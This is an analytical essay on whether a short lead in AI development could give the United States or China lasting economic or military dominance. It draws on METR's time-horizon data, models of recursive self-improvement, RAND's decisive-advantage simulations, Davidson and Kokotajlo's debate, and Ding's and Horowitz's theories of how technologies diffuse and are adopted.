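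The leader's AI could be more or less than 3.2 times as useful, depending on the task. A model that can complete a two-week programming job needs less supervision than one that can manage a week's work, but it won't necessarily produce twice as much good software. For some purposes, the ratio understates the difference. The simulated network attack in UK AISI's tests takes an expert about 20 hours. If horizons carried over to that kind of work, a model with a 40-hour horizon would usually complete the attack, while one with a 13-hour horizon usually would not.

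The measure is also least informative at its highest values. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares it to the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. A model that never failed on the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. An accelerating curve on METR's chart could therefore reach its own T without AI becoming superhuman across the board.

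METR has tried to test models on less tidy work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

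This weakness probably has a lot to do with training. Developers have made models better at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a computer can confirm that its answer is right. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because success may take months to show. D is around four months for tasks that a computer can check, but nobody has a good figure for other tasks.

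### How AI research can feed on itself

Whether progress stays on the steady path or moves to the accelerating one depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI. METR (2026), in a July note, finds that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for research that needs no humans. For the balance of power, it matters more whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

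Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a threshold for this. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Higher efficiency affects further discovery in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if

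a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when efficiency rises by 1 percent and AI gives no extra help, b is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and c is the percentage change in AI capability when efficiency rises by 1 percent. The condition applies when the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed.

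To see why the threshold is 1, suppose efficiency rises tenfold. If the sum is 0.9, researchers make discoveries about 7.9 times as fast. Because that is less than tenfold, efficiency grows more slowly in percentage terms than before, and the acceleration fades. If the sum is 1.1, discoveries come 12.6 times as fast and the growth rate rises by a quarter. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, since the easier improvements tend to come first, so help from AI would have to make up the difference.

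Fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would "unquestionably" start one. On Cunningham and colleagues' model, it would not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or if the machine ran short of another input. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more optimistic that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

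AI researchers could run short of compute for experiments, data, or human judgement about which experiments to run. The acceleration may also stop after a short burst if AI improves only one part of the process. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even the best AI can at most double its speed by rewriting it.

How long each round of improvement takes matters too. The path 1/(T − t) requires AI systems to complete infinitely many rounds before T. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. But training a model or building a chip factory takes a minimum amount of time. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, capability can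 still grow extremely fast, but there is no date T at which it becomes infinite.

A lead can also be measured in model generations. A six-month lead is two generations if each takes three months, but six if automated research cuts that time to one month. If each generation doubles capability, the leader's AI would be 4 times as capable as the rival's in the first case and 64 times as capable in the second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that feedback widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between states could become large differences in power.

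### Whether the acceleration already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues think that it probably does not yet. To apply their condition they rewrite it as

r × u × 6.5 > 1.

The first term, r, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on Epoch's Capabilities Index when training compute rises by a factor of 2.7. The calculation relies on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The last term, u, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

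Nobody has measured u directly, but it can be estimated roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers thought that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts u at 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points, and even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

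This result is fragile. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. With that figure and research effort still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper describes its calculation as very rough and says u is expected to keep rising, so the calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for judging whether the threshold is still ahead.

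METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and published more direct evidence on 5 November, in a study summarised by Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, some thought it made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

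If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, a lead of the same length is worth considerably more. Doubling the pace halves D, which squares the capability ratio at a fixed lag. A six-month lead that gave a ratio of 1.8 at the old pace would give about 3.3 at the new one.

Outsiders cannot check the study, which is its main weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also acknowledges that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Still, METR's staff had not expected the finding, which gave them reason to be careful.

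The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's documents had recently given figures below METR's 1.9, first at least 1.5 times and then 1.7. METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, so the rise does not show that progress accelerated over a few weeks. Judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The estimates of China's lag therefore leave out models that account for some of the acceleration.

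Ajeya Cotra of METR believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. This threshold differs from Cunningham and colleagues' because research can double in speed and then stay at that speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which measures how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. If the number is above one, progress amplifies itself. Self-amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress, and fast progress can also have other causes, such as more spending.

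In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that AI's performance on real work is following METR's curve at all. He compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that real research tasks are messier than METR's benchmark tasks and that AI completes much shorter ones than the benchmark suggests. The length of task that AI could handle with 80 percent reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is strong evidence against reading METR's horizons as a measure of useful work, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and Naam makes little use of what it has released.

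Naam and METR could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues allow that progress could accelerate in narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, without accelerating similarly in the broader abilities on which most economic output depends. In that case, a six-month lead would be worth more and more in software, mathematics and perhaps hacking, but about the same as now in fields that depend on judgement. If broad capability doubled only once a year, for example, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable in those fields.

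### Why the date of a takeoff matters

Writers on AI often use "takeoff" to mean the period when automated research makes AI improve much faster. The state that leads then has the advantage, even if another state leads today. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects an early takeoff to favour the United States and a late one to favour China.

The group's argument is mostly about chips. It estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, and expected those shares to change little through 2027. American companies divide their country's chips among themselves, so even the leading one would have only 15 to 20 percent of the world total. The group assumed that China would put most of its chips into one national project, which would have 10 percent of the world total. The American leader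 would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, which is why China trails by three to six months in the scenario.

A takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would come while Chinese chipmakers were still behind. The group thinks that if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement might delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s.

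The first part of this fits the evidence from 2026. Anthropic's projection that Huawei's output will be 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027 implies an even larger American advantage in new domestic chips, and the reported delays at Z.ai suggest that a lack of compute is holding Chinese developers back. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic about China's chips in 2024. He thought that China's existing manufacturing process was good enough and that Huawei's chips gave only two to three times less performance for the money. But he recognised that it was unclear how many China could make, and so far it seems unable to make enough.

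The dates in the 2030s are harder to believe. If Huawei's output is 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, its annual growth factor would have to be 2.2 times Nvidia's for it to catch up by 2032. The world's AI computing capacity has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. If Nvidia kept up with that, Huawei would need to multiply its output by about seven every year for five years. However, China does not need to match total American output, because on the group's figures a single project with a quarter of America's compute would have as much as the leading American company. Huawei could supply that by 2032 with an annual growth factor about 1.7 times Nvidia's, which is still hard but much less so. Other Chinese chipmakers and imported chips would also help.

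Electricity also points to a later Chinese advantage. Aschenbrenner expected power, not chips, to limit the largest data centres, and noted that in a decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. The AI Futures Project agrees that China has a big advantage in energy but expects the United States to find enough power through 2028. Local opposition makes that less certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But spare power is of little use to China while it lacks the chips for its data centres.

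China could also try to make up for scarce compute with more researchers. The AI Futures Project grants, for the sake of argument, that China might come to have two to four times as much talent, but thinks this would hardly matter. It estimates that even a thousandfold increase in top research talent would speed up progress only 25 times, because researchers would have to wait for compute to test their ideas. This may underestimate the value of talent. If each doubling of the workforce gave the same proportional gain, two to four times the talent would raise the pace by 1.4 to 1.9 times, which is close to the American leader's advantage in compute. Early doublings probably help more than later ones, because the compute shortage worsens as the workforce grows. The group's stronger argument is that methods leak between countries, so neither can keep a large lead in them for long.

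The likely date of a takeoff therefore matters, and the evidence on it conflicts. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. METR's November study found no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, although METR was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles. Naam's data on real research tasks suggest a later date, which would give China more time to build chips and use its electricity.

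## Whether an economic lead grows or fades

An economic lead fades if the follower catches up by copying. But the income and experience it brings can also help the leader get further ahead. Whether a few months' lead in AI still matters in twenty years depends largely on which effect is stronger.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma (2026), contains the most complete model of the problem. Sytsma examines when such feedback gives the leader a decisive economic advantage, which the follower cannot undo in time to matter. This depends on whether the lead will keep growing, not on its current size, so even a state that is far ahead lacks a decisive advantage if its rival is catching up. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn its wealth into military or political dominance.

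### The RAND model

Sytsma compares a leader and a follower on four gaps. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much work AI does in their economies. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and power that run the AI, and the capital gap, k, covers other machines and buildings. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per head is

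y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z),

where 0.3 is capital's share of income. If investors respond quickly, k rises to match y and the income gap is simply x + z. If they respond slowly, k moves towards y by 7 to 12 percent of the difference each year. A combined lead of 22 percent in technology and deployment would then bring a 15 percent lead in income at first and 22 percent in the end.

During a head start of a few months or years, the leader gets a bonus in technology, deployment and hardware. Afterwards the gaps change at these yearly rates:

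change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

change in h = λh·h + μ·y

The three λ terms are normally negative, because a gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. If λx is −0.14, half the technology gap disappears in five years. Three other terms widen the gaps, because running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and a richer state can build more hardware (μ). A further term holds deployment back when it outpaces hardware.

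Suppose that hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of x supports a deployment gap of about ρx/|λz|, the level at which the advantage of having better AI balances the follower's catching up. Experience from that deployment adds βρx/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|x. The lead fades if copying removes more than experience adds, which means

λx × λz > β × ρ.

The full stability condition also requires λx + λz to be negative. For example, if both λ terms are −0.2 and ρ is 0.4, the deployment gap settles at twice the technology gap. With β at 0.05, experience adds 10 percent to the technology gap each year and copying removes 20 percent, so the lead fades. With β at 0.15, experience adds 30 percent and the lead grows without limit.

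Neither condition includes the length or size of the head start. With the same feedback, a three-month lead and a two-year lead either both fade or both grow, although the longer one gives a larger gap at any date. So for Sytsma, the number of months between American and Chinese models matters less than whether being ahead is helping the leader widen the gap.

### Three routes to a growing lead

The lead can grow through frontier feedback, in which better AI speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying helps the follower. Then λx is positive, λx × λz is negative, and the stability condition fails whatever the values of β and ρ. Recursive self-improvement alone would not be enough to make λx positive, because λx also depends on how fast the follower copies.

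A lead can grow even if λx is negative. This can happen when deployment improves the technology and better technology brings more deployment, fast enough that β × ρ exceeds λx × λz. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It needs plenty of hardware, and a country deploying AI that fast is likely to run short of it.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot afford. With capital that adjusts quickly, this happens if

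β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

For a rough estimate of the spending this takes, suppose λx is −0.15, λh is −0.2 and β is 0.5. The lead then grows only if μ is above about 0.046, which on Sytsma's scale means spending roughly 4.6 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. He estimates that the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4 percent of world output. Aschenbrenner forecasts $1 trillion a year in AI investment by 2027, which would be about 3 percent of US output even if all of it were American. So the hardware route seems to require spending more than continuing at recent rates would provide, but not an impossible amount. But β is a guess, and a lower value would raise the threshold.

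Scarce hardware can also keep the lead from growing without limit. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and all three λ terms are −0.15. With unlimited hardware the lead would grow, because β × ρ (0.08) exceeds λx × λz (0.0225). But the hardware shortage limits what the leader can learn from deployment, so the gap stays bounded.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. He counted how often the leader's income per head reached a hundred times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes per head, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

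| Head start | Lead fades, fast / slow capital | Gap reaches 100-fold, fast / slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs the lead kept growing, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years. As the stability condition implies, a longer head start hardly changes how often the lead fades, but it does make an extreme gap more likely within 20 years.

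Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had frontier feedback. Another 80 reached it through hardware and only two through the development flywheel. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to that gap as about 10 years with frontier feedback and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with frontier feedback took only three years.

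These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5 percent of that range is positive, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had frontier feedback. About 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82, or 5 percent, of the other 1,500 or so. The 5 percent figure is the relevant one for a reader who doubts that AI research will widen the gap between states.

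The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automated research would make AI software improve three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up, assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and assumes that a quarter of the gain remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. These assumptions imply that the leader's technology grows faster than the follower's by about 0.5 log points a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so it equals 0.5 only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that level, the leader pulls away in the model faster than the estimate supports.

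The estimate also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. If the follower automates its own research six months later, the leader gains an extra 0.5 log points a year for only those six months. That leaves its technology about 28 percent better, and the follower then gets the same speed-up. An extra 0.5 log points a year would produce a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years, but only if the leader kept automated research to itself throughout.

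### Testing the other assumptions

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits the gains from adding more AI. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and concludes that a decisive economic advantage remains possible. For example, if AI already does nine times as much work as people, 1 percent more AI adds 0.9 percent to effective labour when the two are perfect substitutes. When they are close but imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, it adds 0.75 percent, so relaxing the assumption changes little.

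His conclusion is less convincing if AI and people are complements, meaning that production needs some of both. With an elasticity of 0.5, his formula gives only 0.1 percent, and the figure falls towards zero as AI spreads. A leader could then use far more AI than the follower and earn little extra from it. Better technology would still raise the leader's income directly, because in the model technology also makes human work more productive.

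Sytsma also keeps the λ terms constant, although copying may get easier as the gap widens and the follower has more to copy. He acknowledges that some growing leads would then shrink and others would settle at a very large but finite size. He draws each term independently and leaves out failures to control AI. He tests some of his assumptions, and cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 barely changes how often the lead grows.

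The two-bloc model leaves out alliances and most trade. A real follower could buy some of the leader's AI, which would raise the follower's output but might also weaken its reason to build its own. The model also measures income per head rather than total output. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead per head would be about a 24-fold lead in total output, which is still an enormous advantage.

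### How a follower could respond

Sytsma tested two policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income per head is five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its access to advanced hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through product standards and purchasing rules.

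Neither policy does much once there is frontier feedback. Even the strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of cases, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years. Containment prevented one in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Without frontier feedback, denial prevented the gap in 30 percent of cases in its weak form, 68 percent in its medium form and 93 percent in its strong form, although these figures come from only about 80 runs. Containment prevented it in 10 to 19 percent.

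Acting earlier helps most against frontier feedback, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower applied it early. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. His results support this less well when the lead grows through hardware, because strong denial then worked almost as well later as earlier, and weakening it reduced its effect far more than delaying it did.

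Denial is also difficult in practice. It resembles American export controls, but in the model the poorer follower imposes it on the richer leader. It can work only if the follower controls something the leader needs and cannot soon replace. The follower's government also has to notice in time. American output per head is already about six times China's at market exchange rates, for reasons that have little to do with AI, so Beijing would learn more from whether that ratio was rising than from its level.

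In a shorter article, Sytsma adds that China might gain an advantage by deploying AI and building infrastructure on a large scale, even without the best models. If so, the United States could lead in x while China led in z. A model with a single leader describes that situation poorly.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimate behind Sytsma's upper limit, considers a more extreme outcome in his essay for Forethought. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, so the larger economy would pull away. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

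His curve for each country is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. It implies a growth rate of k × Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two blocs that produce 60 and 40, with k = 1/6000.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
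| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc grows by 1 percent a year at first and by 10 percent in year 90, while the smaller one never reaches 2 percent. The larger bloc is dominant well before year 100, when the formula implies that its output becomes infinite, which is impossible in practice.

The smaller bloc is following the same path 50 years behind, since it takes 50 years to reach the 60 that the larger one started with. A lead of a few months gives a much smaller advantage. If two equal blocs were six months apart and output doubled every year, the leader would be only 1.4 times as large. For the leader to produce 99 percent of their joint output, output would have to double about every four weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but he expects that soon after AGI, physical capital will take about a year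 to double. So a short lead in AI will not give the leader that large a share unless factories and robots can also multiply extremely fast, or the leader already has a much larger economy.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

Countries that trade grow together, so the size of the trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have just over half. He also thinks that a lead in AI could lift the United States alone above half.

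No country can make everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade would be very costly. Davidson replies that if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a state with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover from the fall in about 19 months. The state could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

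This reply depends on everyone losing the same share of output. If the bloc that produces 60 fell to a third of its output and the bloc that produces 40 fell to half, each would produce 20 and the larger bloc would have lost its advantage. The leader may well lose a larger share, because the most advanced economy probably depends most on specialised foreign suppliers.

A bloc might also hesitate to break away because of the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Everyone could foresee this and refuse to start. Davidson answers that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that within one country the government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. This is convincing for a single country but less so for an alliance, since governments change and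 members would give up trade for a dominance that might end up belonging mostly to the United States.

### Copying and secrecy

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. To prevent this, a leading state would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Each sale benefits both companies, but the buyer's country also learns something about the technology, and neither company has to pay for that effect.

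AI could make this worse for the leader, because most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories. American AI companies compete for the business, so German companies may keep much of the profit. The robots then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson therefore thinks outgrowing the rest of the world would take a concerted effort, most likely by the United States and its allies against authoritarian states, or by a small group that had seized control of the government.

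Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that copying might be too slow to close a lead. If AI makes research 10 to 100 times as fast, he wrote, leaks and spying will not speed up to match, because people and institutions will still work at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can also use everyone else's published work, so it can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

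In a later exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo added that secrecy should get easier once AI does the research. Fewer people would know anything worth stealing, a human spy could not join a team of AI systems, and a company could control what its AI discloses more easily than what thousands of employees disclose. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that most copying came from products and publications. He also asked why copying should stay slow if the follower has AI to help. Kokotajlo replied that in a very fast takeoff, a follower six months behind would have much weaker AI than the leader, and whatever it copied would be obsolete by the time it finished.

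Davidson and Kokotajlo came close to agreeing that the outcome depends on how much industry the leader builds before software progress levels off. Davidson accepted that copying might fail while software was improving explosively, but expected others to get equally good AI once that progress levelled off. If the new factories and robots took many more years to build, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time software levelled off. His view requires industry to grow almost as explosively as software, which seems unlikely for the first factories, since people would have to build them with existing machines.

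Kokotajlo has also said that his 2019 argument contained a serious mistake, and that a decisive lead becomes less likely as more projects share in the acceleration. That weakens his argument as it applies to competition between the United States and China, whose best models have stayed within months of each other.

Even a leader that kept its secrets would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It isn't clear why other states would allow this while they could still resist.

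### Britain's industrial lead

Britain is the best historical test of these arguments, because it led in a technology that transformed the economy and tried to stop others from copying it. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and Davidson uses this rise to estimate how much an AI lead could increase a country's share. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 72 percent of world output. The same increase in China's ratio would give it two thirds.

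Britain's rise is a weak guide to what AI would do. It took 400 years, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution. To make the same relative gain in 20 years, the American economy would have to grow about 11 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. Britain also stopped far short of half of world output, the point at which, on Davidson's curve, a bloc could outgrow everyone else.

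Britain also failed to keep its industrial technology secret. Kokotajlo recalls that it passed laws to keep the technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Sytsma cites Britain's monopoly on machinery as a lead that faded despite active efforts to protect it. In his model's terms, British profits and experience were not enough to preserve the lead as countries such as Germany and the United States copied the technology. But the copying took generations, and many poorer countries never caught up. Whether a lead fades therefore depends partly on the rival, and China has the engineers and factories to copy quickly.

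Kokotajlo's explanation, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, is that spies had decades and an entire economy to steal from, whereas a single company could hoard its AI discoveries and would need to do so for only a few months or years. This is a real difference, but hoarding would make it harder for the company to extend its lead, because only frontier feedback works well in secret. The development flywheel and the hardware route both require the leader to deploy AI widely and earn money from it, which gives rivals products to study and models to distil.

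A leader could get around this by selling what its AI produces, such as new drugs or chip designs, but not access to the AI itself, much as Britain sold cloth while trying to keep its textile machines at home. Rivals would learn less from a drug than from the AI that produced it, and there would be no skilled workers to lure abroad. So far, though, the leading American AI companies mostly sell access to their models.

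## How AI models become productivity and fielded forces

A state whose companies build a better model still has to find useful work for it, as does a customer who buys access. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The AGI would have to do specific, worthwhile tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AI might inspect ships' hulls as well as any diver, but if the robot it needs costs more per inspection than a diver, the navy is no better off. The report adds that turning AGI into power could sometimes be unworkable.

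CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth, more influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects that follow from the rest. The last two could easily hurt the state that gets AGI first. If its AI escaped control, or if mass unemployment turned its citizens against the government, that state might end up weaker than before. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society.

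CNAS calls its own analysis "informed speculation", since nobody has yet had AGI to use. The firmer evidence comes from earlier technologies.

### Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that using new technology widely matters much more to a state's rise than inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which many industries can use and which keep improving for decades. Their full benefits come only after other technologies have changed to fit them.

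Ding disputes an older view that a state becomes dominant by monopolising a few leading industries soon after the key inventions. *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's favourable review of Ding's book, sets out this view. If the older view is correct, a short lead at the frontier could be very valuable. If Ding is right, the gains arrive over decades and go to the state with the most engineers who can put the technology to work.

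Ding's evidence includes the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain and Germany. He thinks the country rose because its whole economy gradually adopted interchangeable parts, electricity, industrial chemistry and the internal combustion engine, not because of American inventions in steel or cars.

Electricity fits this account only partly. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) dates the take-off of American electrification to the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. By then the United States had already overtaken its rivals, so interchangeable parts and the other technologies must account for most of its rise. But the delay supports Ding's claim that the gains come late. Pruet and colleagues recall that factories at first used electricity as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power. The large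 gains came after toolmakers built machines with their own motors, which let factories standardise their work and expand.

Japan's experience with computers is a better test, because the older view predicted the wrong outcome. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because American firms used computers more widely and had far more software engineers to draw on. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan between 2000 and 2005.

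Three industrial revolutions are few cases on which to base a theory of how great powers rise, and each has other possible explanations. Japan's financial crash at the start of the 1990s is an obvious one. The theory also largely leaves out politics. Daniel Drezner's contribution to a set of reviews, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". But politics affects how fast a technology spreads, since governments can subsidise it at home or cut off a rival's supply of parts.

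The most serious objection is that AI may be unlike electricity. Countries needed engineers to redesign factories around electric power. If AI could do the equivalent work itself, data centres would supply the skill that is scarce in Ding's theory, and the state with the best models and the most chips would also adopt them fastest. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects something like this. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts that superintelligence will compress a century of military advances into less than a decade. Ding and Dafoe accept that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its ability to act autonomously, and offer their comparison only as a first guide.

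### Cost and organisational change in armed forces

Armed forces have their own reasons for adopting technology slowly. According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he applies to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, money and organisation determine which forces benefit from a new technology. The financial barrier depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology comes from the commercial market. The organisational barrier is high if the technology disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

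A costly technology that fits existing habits favours rich, established armed forces, but a cheap one that requires reorganisation can let a newer or less successful rival overtake them. Horowitz considers this an important way for the balance of power to change. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them, and for a while it could move its forces faster than anyone else.

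Aircraft carriers are expensive and hard to organise around. The Soviet Union tried for decades to learn carrier warfare and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, the Chinese navy had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

Organisational resistance can hinder some military uses of AI but not others. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI to analyse drone video, which helps analysts without threatening anyone influential. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, would have taken over work that pilots did. The US military declined to fund its production, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance.

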